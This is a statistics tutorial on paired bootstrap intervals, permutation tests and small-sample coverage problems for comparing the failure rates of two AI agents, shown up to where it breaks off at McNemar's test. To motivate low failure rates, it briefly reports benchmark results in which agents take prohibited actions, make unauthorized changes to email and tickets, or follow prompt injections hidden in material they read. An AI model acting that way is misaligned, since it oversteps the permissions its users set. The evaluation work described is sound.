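# Paired Bootstrap Intervals for Small Differences in Failure Rates, and How to Read a Null Contrast in Agent Evaluations

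## Two agents, the same tasks, and a few failures

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a company database. To choose between two agents, developers usually test both on the same fixed set of tasks and count the failures. If both agents are good, each fails only a few percent of the tasks, and the gap between their failure rates depends on a handful of tasks that one failed and the other passed. The paired bootstrap, which redraws the observed tasks at random thousands of times, is a common way to put a margin of error around this gap. The resulting range often includes zero, and readers can easily conclude too much or too little from that.

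### What an evaluation records

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria. A run (Anthropic calls it a "trial") is one attempt by one agent at one task. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores the run. For many tasks, the score depends on the state of the world after the run, not on what the agent reports. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. From here on, each score is either pass or failure.

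The "agent" in such a test is a model and its harness, the software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its tool calls. So agents A and B may be two different models, or one model before and after a change to its instructions. The same agent may also pass a task on one run and fail it on another.

A system's failure rate is the probability that it fails a task drawn from the population the test set represents. We estimate it with the share of runs that fail. In reliability testing, this share is low by design. Anthropic advises that a regression suite, which consists of tasks the agent already handles, should have a pass rate of nearly 100% so that any decline is easy to see.

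Failure rates in safety tests are low because the better agents seldom take prohibited actions. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave 12 models office requests, such as approving a payment, in simulated companies whose records permitted the action in some cases but not others. When the records did not permit it, GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol each took a prohibited action in 0.9% of runs, Gemini 4 in 1.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.7%, and the weakest model in 37.3%. Each model ran the 187 cases without permission three times, so 0.9% is five of 561 runs and 1.8% is ten.

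Other tests of current agents give figures of the same order. *SEAM* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports harmful action rates of 0.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks hidden in material the agent reads never succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test that allowed 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor. Rates were higher in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), where 11 models made unauthorized changes to email, calendars and support tickets in 5.5% to 25.9% of runs.

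Low failure rates are desirable, but they make agents harder to compare. Zhao and Lin ran a smaller follow-up experiment in which four of six models had at most one harmful run in 84, and they concede that this limits how well the test can distinguish between models.

### The paired table

Take an invented example with realistic numbers. Agents A and B each attempt the same 500 tasks once. A fails 15 of them (3.0%) and B fails 10 (2.0%). Because both attempted every task, each task falls into one of four cells:

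| | B fails | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| **A passes** | 6 | 479 | 485 |
| **Total** | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The difference is always A's failure rate minus B's, so a positive value means that A fails more often. Many papers subtract success rates instead, so a positive value in them favours the first system. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a study of training methods for web agents, is one example.

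Now score each task by itself. Write 1 if only A fails it, −1 if only B fails it, and 0 if the two agents do equally well or equally badly. The average of these scores is the paired difference:

(11 × 1 + 6 × (−1) + 483 × 0) / 500 = (11 − 6) / 500 = 0.010

That is 1.0 percentage point, the same as 3.0% minus 2.0%. The 483 tasks with equal outcomes add nothing to the sum and affect the difference only through the divisor. Adding another 500 easy tasks that both agents pass would halve the difference to 0.5 points without revealing anything new about where the agents differ.

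Only the other 17 tasks help show which agent is better. These tasks are discordant, meaning that exactly one agent fails each of them. The discordance is their share of the test set, here 17/500 or 3.4%. Some evaluations publish these counts. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of 849 tasks in which agents write proofs that Rust programs are correct, lists for each pair of systems how many tasks only the first proved and how many only the second proved.

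### These 500 tasks, or tasks like them

Agent B did better on these 500 tasks, with 10 failures against 15. If the grader made no mistakes, this is a simple count and needs no interval. *Task Success Is Not Enough* treats its own rates this way. Each model attempted each task once, at the setting that suppresses random variation in its output, and the paper calls the resulting rates "exact on the fixed corpus".

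A different and usually more important question is which agent would do better on the population of tasks that the 500 represent, since agents are deployed on tasks outside the test set. The 500 tasks are a sample from that population. Another 500 of the same kind might have split the discordant tasks 8 to 9 instead of 11 to 6, which would have erased B's lead. An interval estimates the difference in failure rates across the population.

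The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has given the two quantities separate names. NIST's *New Report* summarises a guide by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, and distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the items in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar items. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, because they must also allow for the choice of items. As a result two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. (Benchmark accuracy can carry an interval too, if it means how the agents would do on average over repeated runs of the same items. The plain count of failures in one set of runs does not.)

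Generalizing from the sample to the population requires an assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly assumes that the test questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. In the simplest version, the draws are also independent, so knowing that one task is in the test gives no information about which others are.

Few test sets are drawn this way. In Zhao and Lin's set, for example, Claude-based agents drafted and reviewed the tasks, all the text is in English, and public incidents inspired 18 of the 79 base items. The population for such a set is something like all the tasks the same process would have produced had it continued, which may or may not resemble the requests an agent receives in a real company. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), which tests agents on 50 engineering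 briefs, warns that its intervals do not cover generalization to an independently sampled industrial population. The bootstrap does not solve this problem. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that even methods called "non-parametric" depend on random sampling or randomization, which is easy to write down but hard to achieve.

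So an interval estimates how far off this difference might be if these tasks were a random draw. The evaluator has to defend that assumption on grounds that have little to do with statistics.

### From the table to an interval

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one random sample to another. Miller's formula for a paired comparison takes the variance of the per-task scores (the 1s, 0s and −1s), divides it by the number of tasks and takes the square root. In the running example the variance is 0.034, so the standard error is √(0.034/500), or 0.82 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 1.0 ± 1.6 percentage points, or −0.6 to +2.6.

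Someone who knew only the two failure rates, and treated them as coming from separate sets of tasks, would get a standard error of 0.99 points. Pairing improves on that because the agents tend to find the same tasks hard. The gain depends on how far their failures overlap, which the two rates alone do not reveal. All three rows below have A at 3.0% and B at 2.0%:

| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
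|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

For the same reason, a claim about a difference needs an interval for the difference, not a check of whether the error bars around each agent's rate overlap. By the usual formula, the interval for A's rate is 1.5% to 4.5% and for B's is 0.8% to 3.2% in every row. These intervals overlap heavily whether the uncertainty of the difference is 1.00 or 0.45.

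### What a 95% interval promises

A confidence interval is a range that a fixed procedure calculates from the data. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in the 1930s. The 95% in a 95% interval describes the procedure. If the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, with fresh tasks each time, and all the assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The share that actually contain it is the procedure's coverage.

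A 95% interval can contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) chose true accuracies for imaginary models, simulated test results from them, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for a single model's accuracy contained it 92.5% of the time.

The 95% guarantee does not apply to any single interval. The range from −0.6 to +2.6 either contains the true difference or does not, and Greenland and colleagues stress that 95% is not the probability that it does. Getting such a probability requires a Bayesian credible interval, which also needs a prior distribution describing which differences were plausible before the test. The 95% also does not apply to the next estimate. If the evaluator drew 500 fresh tasks and estimated the difference again, the new estimate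 would have only about an 83% chance of falling inside the original interval, even under ideal conditions.

These are not beginners' errors. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers saw a 95% interval and six statements about it, all of them false. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. (Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire's method, but similar surveys in Spain and China also found high error rates.)

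### Significance and null contrasts

Many papers report a test alongside the interval or instead of it. The test starts from a null hypothesis, here that A and B have the same failure rate in the population. The P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption were true. The evaluator chooses a significance level, usually 5%, before seeing the data. If the P value is at or below that level, the difference is called statistically significant. When the population failure rates are equal, a valid test at the 5% level finds a statistically significant difference at most 5% of the time.

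For paired passes and failures, the null hypothesis is that each discordant task is equally likely to go against either system. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* uses this hypothesis for its own comparisons. Under it, the 17 discordant tasks in the running example are like 17 tosses of a fair coin. A split of 11 to 6 or more lopsided, in either direction, comes up about 33% of the time, so P = 0.33 and the difference is not significant. The test is two-sided because it counts large leads for either A or B.

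A 95% interval contains every hypothetical difference that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject. The test therefore rejects "no difference" exactly when the interval excludes zero, as Bowyer and colleagues note for the standard formula. In the example, the estimate is 1.21 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 needed to reject, which corresponds to P = 0.23. The coin-toss calculation gave 0.33 because it counts the possible splits exactly, while the standard formula uses a bell-curve approximation. Neither calculation rejects "no difference" here, but in a close case they could disagree, because the correspondence between interval and test is exact only if both come from the same method.

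A comparison whose interval contains zero is a null contrast. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* follows the usual convention of calling a training variant credibly better or worse than the baseline only if the 95% interval excludes zero, and otherwise recording no credible difference. By that rule, A against B is a null contrast. But the label describes only this result, and more tasks could change it. If the agents had attempted 5,000 tasks and failed in the same proportions, with 110 failures by A alone and 60 by B alone, the difference would still be 1.0 point, but the interval would run from 0.5 to 1.5.

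## How the paired bootstrap builds an interval

The interval of −0.6 to +2.6 points in the running example came from a formula, but the paired bootstrap produces the same range by simulation. A program builds thousands of artificial test sets from the 500 observed tasks, recomputes the difference on each, and reports how far the results spread.

### The procedure

```
for each task i:
    score[i] = (1 if A fails, else 0) - (1 if B fails, else 0)

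repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 500 tasks at random, with replacement
    record the average score of the drawn tasks

lower end = 2.5th percentile of the 10,000 averages
upper end = 97.5th percentile of the 10,000 averages
```

"With replacement" means that a task goes back into the pool after each draw, so it can enter the same artificial test set several times or not at all. On average, each artificial set, called a bootstrap replicate, leaves out about 37% of the tasks. One replicate might contain 14 tasks that only A fails and 4 that only B fails, a difference of 2.0 points. Another might contain 8 and 9, a difference of −0.2. The program cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the 10,000 differences, and the remaining range, from −0.6 to +2.6 points, is the percentile interval.

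The two outcomes on a task must stay together in every resample. Drawing 500 of A's outcomes and, separately, 500 of B's also produces an interval, but a wider one, because it treats the agents as if they had attempted different tasks.

### Why redrawing the same tasks works

Ideally, an evaluator would repeatedly draw 500 fresh tasks from the population and see how the difference varies, but that is too expensive. Efron (1979) proposed in *Bootstrap Methods* to estimate this variation from the observed data alone, and applied this to problems such as the variance of a median and the error rates of a classifier.

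The bootstrap uses the sample in place of the population. Among the 500 tasks, 2.2% fail only with A, 1.2% fail only with B, and 96.6% have the same outcome with both. Drawing from these tasks with replacement is equivalent to drawing from an infinite population with the same shares, where the true difference is the observed 1.0 point. The gaps between the replicates' differences and 1.0 therefore approximate how far the observed difference might be from the true difference in the real population.

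The method entered language technology through machine translation. Researchers there score systems with BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a human reference. BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so the usual standard error formula does not apply to it. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, drew 1,000 replicates of a test set, scored both systems on each, and declared one better if it won at least 95% of the time. In the running example, B has fewer failures than A in about 86% of replicates, so this rule would not declare B better. (The rule is looser than a 95% interval, which excludes zero only if about 97.5% of replicates fall on the same side.)

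Koehn acknowledged that treating the sample as the population is an assumption, and tested it. He took a system's BLEU score on 30,000 sentences as its true score, and 97 of 100 intervals computed from 300-sentence test sets contained it. For two systems only 0.5 BLEU points apart, 13 of the 100 test sets led to a conclusion about which was better, and 12 of those 13 conclusions were right. This is good evidence for using the method with BLEU, but it applies only partly to rare failures, because every sentence contributes to a BLEU score, whereas A and B differ on only 17 tasks. All the systems Koehn compared really did differ, so the experiment could not show how often the method finds a difference between equally good systems.

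Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, extended the study to other language tasks. O'Connor's lecture slides, *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (2018), reprint their check on programs that parse sentences. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues treated 24,000 sentences as the population and drew test sets of 1,600 from it. When the bootstrap gave a P value close to 0.05, the system that led on the test set was also better in the population 92% of the time. When they instead took P values close to 0.05 from a test set of Wall Street Journal text, the leading system also led on the 24,000 sentences, which came from other kinds of writing, only 48% of the time, no better than chance. Redrawing tasks imitates taking a new sample from the same source, so it gives no information about a different source.

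### What the simulation computes

With one run per task, the simulation can be described exactly. Each draw has probability 11/500 of picking a task that only A fails, 6/500 of picking one that only B fails, and 483/500 of picking one that adds nothing to the difference. A replicate consists of 500 draws, and its counts of these three kinds of task follow a multinomial distribution, which extends coin tossing to more than two outcomes.

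Its spread has a simple formula. Let b be the number of tasks that only A fails, c the number that only B fails, and n the number of tasks. A single draw scores 1, −1 or 0. The average of its square is (b + c)/n and its own average is (b − c)/n, so its variance is

(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

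In the example this is √(17 − 25/500)/500 = √16.95/500 = 0.0082, or 0.82 points, as before. The second term under the root is 0.05, which is negligible next to 17. When failures are rare, the standard error is therefore close to √(b + c)/n, which an evaluator can check quickly. Here, A's 5 extra failures have a standard error of about √17, or 4.1 failures.

Using the bootstrap for a simple difference in failure rates does no harm but adds no information, because the 10,000 rounds of simulation approximate a number that can be calculated directly. Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for averages over many questions unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. The blog post *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc* makes the same point about simple averages but praises the bootstrap for metrics such as BLEU that are hard to analyze mathematically. The bootstrap is also useful for the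 ratio of two failure rates (1.5 in the example) and for tasks that come in related groups, where the evaluator has to change what the program draws.

### What pairing buys

The gain from pairing comes from one term in the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance measures how far the two agents' failures coincide. For passes and failures, it is the share of tasks that both fail minus the share expected if their failures were unrelated. The example gives:

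| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A's scores | 0.03 × 0.97 | 0.0291 |
| Variance of B's scores | 0.02 × 0.98 | 0.0196 |
| Covariance | 4/500 − 0.03 × 0.02 | 0.0074 |
| Variance of the difference, unpaired | 0.0291 + 0.0196 | 0.0487 |
| Variance of the difference, paired | 0.0487 − 2 × 0.0074 | 0.0339 |

The last two rows correspond to the standard errors of 0.99 and 0.82 points given earlier. Pairing removes 30% of the variance. An evaluator using separate sets of tasks would need about 720 tasks for each agent to get the same precision.

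When failures are rare, counting them gives nearly the same answer. The unpaired variance grows with all the failures, here 15 + 10 = 25. The paired variance grows only with the discordant tasks, here 17, because each task that both agents fail drops out of both agents' totals. The agents share 4 failures, whereas if they failed independently they would share 0.3 on average and pairing would gain nothing.

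Pairing therefore adds little precision when agents rarely fail the same tasks. They may have different weaknesses, or one of them may hardly fail at all. Their failures may also be largely random. Miller's derivation shows that the covariance depends only on the agents' underlying chances of failing each task, not on random variation between runs. Still, pairing requires no extra runs if both agents attempt the same tasks anyway.

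Pairing narrows the interval more for some metrics than for others. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 403 Earth science tasks and bootstrapped the tasks 2,000 times, giving intervals for two models separately and for their paired difference. On a graded score for tool use, the paired interval is about 16% narrower than the separate intervals would imply without pairing. On the proportion of numerical answers within tolerance, the models reached 22.9% and 5.9%, so they could have few successes in common, and the paired interval is only about 5% narrower.

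The gain can also change how an evaluator reads a result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs of a model on 500 software repair tasks. B scored higher than A throughout, but with an unpaired bootstrap A came out ahead in many replicates and the difference looked meaningless. With a paired bootstrap, B's lead was 1.7 standard errors, still short of 1.96 but no longer negligible. Wang also offers a rule of thumb, based on many pairs of models, that the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. The running example roughly fits this rule, with standard errors of 0.82 points for the difference and 0.76 for A alone. But Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and the paper leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of test.

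Checking whether two separate intervals overlap can miss differences that the paired interval detects. In the same example, B's own standard error is 0.63 points, so the separate 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference exceeds 1.96 × (0.76 + 0.63) = 2.7 points. At the same level of noise, the paired interval excludes zero once the difference exceeds 1.96 × 0.82 = 1.6 points. A reader who relies on the overlap check would therefore dismiss a 2-point difference that the paired data support.

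### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

The same set of replicates can yield different intervals. The percentile interval takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as they stand.

The basic interval reflects the replicates around the estimate. If replicates can exceed the observed difference by as much as 1.6 points, then the observed difference may exceed the truth by 1.6 points, so the lower end should be 1.6 points below the estimate. In general, the lower end is twice the estimate minus the 97.5th percentile of the replicates, and the upper end is twice the estimate minus the 2.5th percentile. O'Connor's slides reprint a theorem that, under regularity conditions, the error in this interval's coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

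The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) reads off other percentiles, after correcting for two features of the replicates. The bias correction, z₀, measures whether the replicates centre on the estimate, and it is zero if half of them fall below it. The acceleration, a, measures how the standard error changes as the true value changes. The program estimates it by leaving out one task at a time and recomputing the difference. In place of the 2.5th percentile, the method then takes the percentile

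Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)))

where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a share of the bell curve. For the upper end, +1.96 replaces −1.96. If z₀ and a are both zero, the result is the ordinary percentile interval.

In the running example z₀ and a are both about 0.01, so BCa uses roughly the 2.9th and 97.8th percentiles, and the choice of method hardly matters. It matters more when the discordant tasks all go one way. The right-hand column below takes 500 tasks of which only A fails 5, only B fails none, and the difference is again 1.0 point:

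| Method | Split of 11 to 6 | Split of 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, ±1.96 SE | −0.6 to 2.6 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Percentile | −0.6 to 2.6 | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| Basic | −0.6 to 2.6 | 0.0 to 1.8 |
| BCa | −0.6 to 2.6 or 2.8 | 0.4 to 2.2 |

With a split of 5 to 0, the replicates have a longer tail above the estimate than below it. The basic method flips this tail downward, while BCa lengthens it upward, so their lower ends are 0.4 points apart. The direction of BCa's correction is easier to justify, because counts vary more when the true rate is higher. But BCa's endpoints also depend on how the program treats replicates equal to the estimate, which are about 18% of the total here. The interval in the table comes from counting half of them as below the estimate. Counting none of them as below gives 0.2 to 2.0, the same as the percentile interval.

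Even with these refinements, bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when few tasks are discordant. Three of the four intervals for the 5 to 0 split exclude zero, but the exact test does not reject "no difference" at the 5% level, because five fair coin tosses all land on the same side 6% of the time.

### How many replicates to draw

Because the replicates are random, two analysts with the same data can get slightly different intervals. This Monte Carlo error depends only on the number of replicates. O'Connor recommends 10,000 to 100,000 and points out that the analyst can always reduce the error to almost nothing by running more. Koehn used 1,000, and Nguyen and colleagues used 2,000.

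With 500 tasks, the difference changes in steps of 0.2 points, so an endpoint can only move by whole steps. In the running example, about 2.2% of replicates lie above +2.6, just below the 2.5% cutoff. With 1,000 replicates, chance moves the upper end to +2.8 in roughly one analysis in five. With 10,000, this happens in fewer than one in a hundred. The BCa row gives "2.6 or 2.8" because the percentile that BCa requires lies almost exactly on the boundary between those two steps, and even 10,000 replicates are not enough to determine which value is correct.

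Reporting a fixed random seed with the result lets others reproduce the interval exactly. For a simple difference, a program can also sum the multinomial probabilities instead of simulating. Adding replicates reduces simulation error, but not the uncertainty that comes from having 500 tasks, 17 of them discordant.

### Intervals and permutation tests

A permutation test is easy to confuse with the bootstrap because it also shuffles the data thousands of times. It assumes the null hypothesis that the labels "A" and "B" are interchangeable on every task. In each shuffle, the program swaps the two outcomes on each task with probability 1/2, then recomputes the difference. The P value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

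Swapping the two agents' results changes nothing on the 483 tasks that both passed or both failed. On the other 17, it changes the difference from 1 to −1 or the reverse. Of the 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible sign patterns, 43,556 give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6. That is 33%, the same as in the coin-toss test, because the two tests are identical for pass/fail results.

The permutation test simulates equal agents, so its shuffled differences centre on zero. Every shuffle involves the same 17 discordant tasks. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the observed difference of 1.0 point. Its replicates centre on that difference, and the number of discordant tasks in them varies, mostly between 9 and 25.

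A bootstrap can also yield a P value, but the analyst first has to shift the bootstrap distribution's centre to zero. Reading notes by UFAL (2013), a linguistics institute in Prague, describe how Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this by counting the replicates in which the lead was more than twice the observed one. In the running example, that threshold is 2.0 points, and about 9% of replicates exceed it, or 14% if replicates at exactly 2.0 also count. The exact one-sided P value is 17%, so with few discordant tasks it is safer to take the P value from the permutation test.

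The choice between the two methods has mattered less in machine translation, where *Statistical significance testing* (2020) reports that they appear to lead to the same conclusions. It also reports that SacreBLEU, a common scoring tool, has offered both since version 2.0.

### Requiring both

Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a protocol for model training, where a new technique often seems to add a point or two of accuracy. For each of several random seeds, Du trains the old and the new version, tests both on a fixed test set, and records the difference. Du then computes a BCa interval and runs a permutation test on these differences. The new version counts as a significant improvement only if the whole interval lies above zero and the P value is below 0.05.

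Du tried this with three seeds on two image datasets and one news headline dataset. In five of the six comparisons where the new version truly differed from the old, the BCa interval lay above zero. The permutation P value was never below 0.24, so no comparison met the protocol's criteria for an improvement. On the headlines, an unpaired t-test gave P values of 0.03 and 0.003.

Du presents this caution as a guardrail, but with three seeds the outcome was certain in advance. Three differences have only eight possible sign patterns, and at least two of them, the observed pattern and its mirror image, are always as extreme as the result. The exact P value therefore cannot fall below 2/8 = 0.25. The values of 0.24 arise because the program samples the patterns at random. Du suggests that the protocol can detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but with exactly five the minimum P value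 is 2/32 = 0.0625, so reaching significance at the 0.05 level takes at least six.

The BCa interval has the opposite weakness. The average of a resample always lies within the range of the original differences, so if all three differences are positive, the whole interval is above zero. When two methods are equally good and the noise is symmetric, all three differences have the same sign a quarter of the time, so the permutation test was necessary. Du's control comparisons could not reveal this weakness because they used identical versions trained with identical seeds, so every difference was exactly zero.

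Evaluators who adapt the protocol for agents also need to resample tasks instead of seeds, as in the procedure above, if they want to generalize to new tasks. Du's interval describes how the difference varies across retrainings of the models, with the test set fixed. When tasks are resampled, the minimum P value depends on the number of discordant tasks instead of the number of seeds. Five discordant tasks can never reach significance at the 5% level, however large the test set is, and six can do so only if they all favor the same agent.

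## Where the bootstrap breaks down with few failures, and what works instead

With 17 discordant tasks, the percentile interval and the simple formula (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) give the same answer. With four or five, the bootstrap interval can exclude zero even when the exact test finds no significant difference, and with none, the interval has zero width. Comparisons between agents that rarely fail often have five or fewer discordant tasks, especially on test sets of 100 tasks or fewer.

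### Three small cases

Suppose A and B each attempt 100 tasks once, and B passes all of them. The table shows what happens if A fails none, three or four.

| Only A fails | Only B fails | Replicates with no discordant task | Percentile interval (points) | Exact P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.0 to 0.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.8% | 0.0 to 7.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.7% | 1.0 to 8.0 | 0.125 |

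In the first row every task scores 0, so every replicate has a difference of 0 and the interval has no width. Read literally, this means that after 100 tasks there is no uncertainty left, and the agents fail equally often in the whole population. The simple formula also gives an interval with no width, because its standard error is 0.

In the second row, each draw has a 97% chance of missing A's three failures. The probability that a replicate includes none of them in its 100 draws is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. Since more than 2.5% of replicates have a difference of zero, the lower end of the interval, the 2.5th percentile, is zero.

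With a fourth failure, the probability drops to 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%. That is below 2.5%, so the lower end of the interval rises to the next possible value, 1 point, and the interval excludes zero. But the exact test gives P = 0.125, because four fair coins all land on the same side one time in eight.

A larger test set would not change this. If k tasks are discordant and all go the same way, the share of bootstrap replicates that contain none of them is about e⁻ᵏ, whether the set has 100 tasks or 5,000. That share is 5.0% for three tasks and 1.8% for four, so the percentile interval excludes zero once there are four such tasks, while the exact test needs six. The BCa interval does no better, since its lower end is also 1 point in the 4 to 0 case, and its acceleration is undefined (zero divided by zero) when no tasks are discordant.

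### Resampling cannot add failures

The cause is that a replicate contains only tasks that the evaluator observed. If no observed task failed with B alone, no replicate includes one, and no replicate can show B doing worse. But B might well fail alone on 1% of the population, since 37% of 100-task samples would then contain no such task. (Even a rate of about 3% is hard to rule out after no failures in 100.)

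The percentile interval can give false alarms when few tasks are discordant. When two equally good agents produce exactly four discordant tasks, it excludes zero 12.5% of the time. The rate is lower across all test sets because many have too few discordant tasks for the interval to exclude zero at all. If 4% of tasks are discordant on average, the interval excludes zero in about 4% of 100-task sets.

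Missing a real difference is the bigger problem. Suppose A fails alone on 2% of tasks in the population and B never fails alone, so the true difference is 2 points. About 13% of 100-task sets then contain no discordant task, and each gives an interval from 0 to 0. The percentile interval contains the true difference only 87% of the time. Tango's score interval, described below, contains it 98% of the time.

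### What the coverage studies found

Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, measured this problem for the simple formula. He compared ten methods for paired data at 9,100 randomly chosen settings of the true rates, 100 for each sample size from 10 to 100 pairs. He calculated the coverage at each setting exactly instead of simulating it.

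| Method, at a nominal 95% | Average coverage | Worst coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 85.4% | 0.06% |
| Exact conditional interval | 78.2% | 0.06% |
| Score interval, uncorrected | 95.1% | 63.9% |
| Score interval, corrected correlation | 96.7% | 90.3% |
| Exact tail-area interval | 97.7% | 95.5% |

The simple formula's intervals missed the true difference 14.6% of the time, and 12.6 of those 14.6 percentage points came from intervals that lay too close to zero. About 9.5% of its intervals had zero width. The worst figure comes from a setting where discordant pairs were so rare that nearly every sample contained none.

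The exact conditional interval did even worse. It puts an exact interval around the share of discordant pairs that go against A, then multiplies by the observed discordance as if that were known. In the 4 to 0 case this gives −0.8 to 4.0 points. The upper end equals the estimate at any confidence level, so the interval is really one-sided, even though the data don't rule out a difference above 4 points.

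Newcombe's settings had more disagreement than good agents usually show, with a median discordance of 19% against 3.4% in the running example. A second experiment came closer, using 1,000 settings with 1,000 to 100,000 pairs but only 0.5 to 50 discordant pairs expected in each sample. Despite the large samples, coverage for the simple formula fell as low as 39.6%. This happens because, with 0.5 discordant pairs expected, about 61% of samples contain none, and in those the interval always misses any real difference.

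Bootstrap intervals can have very low coverage when failures are rare. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2019) cites a 2013 proof by its first author, Weizhen Wang, that bootstrap intervals for a proportion, or for the difference between two, have a worst-case coverage of zero at any sample size. When the true rates are close enough to zero, almost every sample contains no failures, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. The paper also directly calculates the coverage of 90% intervals comparing independent samples of 30 and 60 observations, and most of the values are below 90%.

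Their calculation does not cover paired data, but the same argument applies. If A fails alone on 0.1% of tasks and B never does, 90% of 100-task sets contain no discordant task, so coverage is below 10%. The 87% coverage at a true difference of 2 points matters more in practice than the worst-case coverage of zero, because the differences missed in the worst case are tiny. The simple formula's worst-case coverage is also zero, so the worst case is no reason to prefer it.

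*A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021) gives a method for repairing the coverage of any interval. The method applies an exact test to every possible value of the difference and keeps the values that the test does not reject. It uses the original interval only to rank how extreme each possible sample is, and it can also start from an estimate with no interval. Repeated repair made the simple formula's intervals 23% wider in total for two independent samples of 8 and 10, and 15% wider for samples of 23 and 32.

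A simpler fix is to add imaginary observations before resampling. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested this on single proportions between 0.5 and 0.95, with samples of 10 to 250 and 2,000 replicates each. At a true success rate of 95% (a 5% failure rate), the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage and fell sharply below it at some sample sizes. BCa improved coverage but still had problems with small samples and high success rates. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure brought coverage to 95% or more throughout, with intervals no wider than BCa's.

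Anglin found the same pattern for the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error. Here the repair is to add one observation to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix, which counts the correct and incorrect classifications for each class. Without it, coverage rarely reached even 90% in samples of 30 to 100.

Anglin did not test paired differences, but the repair is easy to apply to them by adding one imaginary task to each cell of the paired table and then resampling as usual. In the 4 to 0 case, this lowers the bottom of the interval from 1 point to 0. The repair is a sensible precaution for statistics that need the bootstrap, such as the ratio of two failure rates, but better-tested methods exist for a simple difference.

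Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons of language models. They drew success rates for two hypothetical models uniformly between 0 and 1, along with a correlation that was usually positive, and generated results for 3, 10, 30 or 100 shared questions. With few questions, the simple formula and the bootstrap both fell well short of their nominal coverage, while a Bayesian interval that modelled the pairing came close to it.

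This design provides limited evidence about rare failures. It draws success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so both failure rates are below 5% in only one draw out of 400, and the averages mostly describe models that fail often. The design also favours the Bayesian interval, because the main simulations generated data from the same prior that the analysis assumed. An interval that uses the correct prior has the right coverage, averaged over that prior, by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also ran checks with other priors, in which the Bayesian interval's coverage generally stayed at or above that of the simple formula.

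Their comparison also omits score intervals for paired data. For independent samples, they acknowledge that Newcombe's hybrid score interval is better than the simple formula, but say it is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. Their paired result is therefore evidence against the simple formula and the bootstrap, but it doesn't show how a Bayesian interval compares with a good non-Bayesian one.

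### McNemar's exact and mid-p tests

The coin-toss test used so far is the exact version of McNemar's test. With b tasks that only A fails and c that only B fails, its P value is

exact P = 2 × P(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses)

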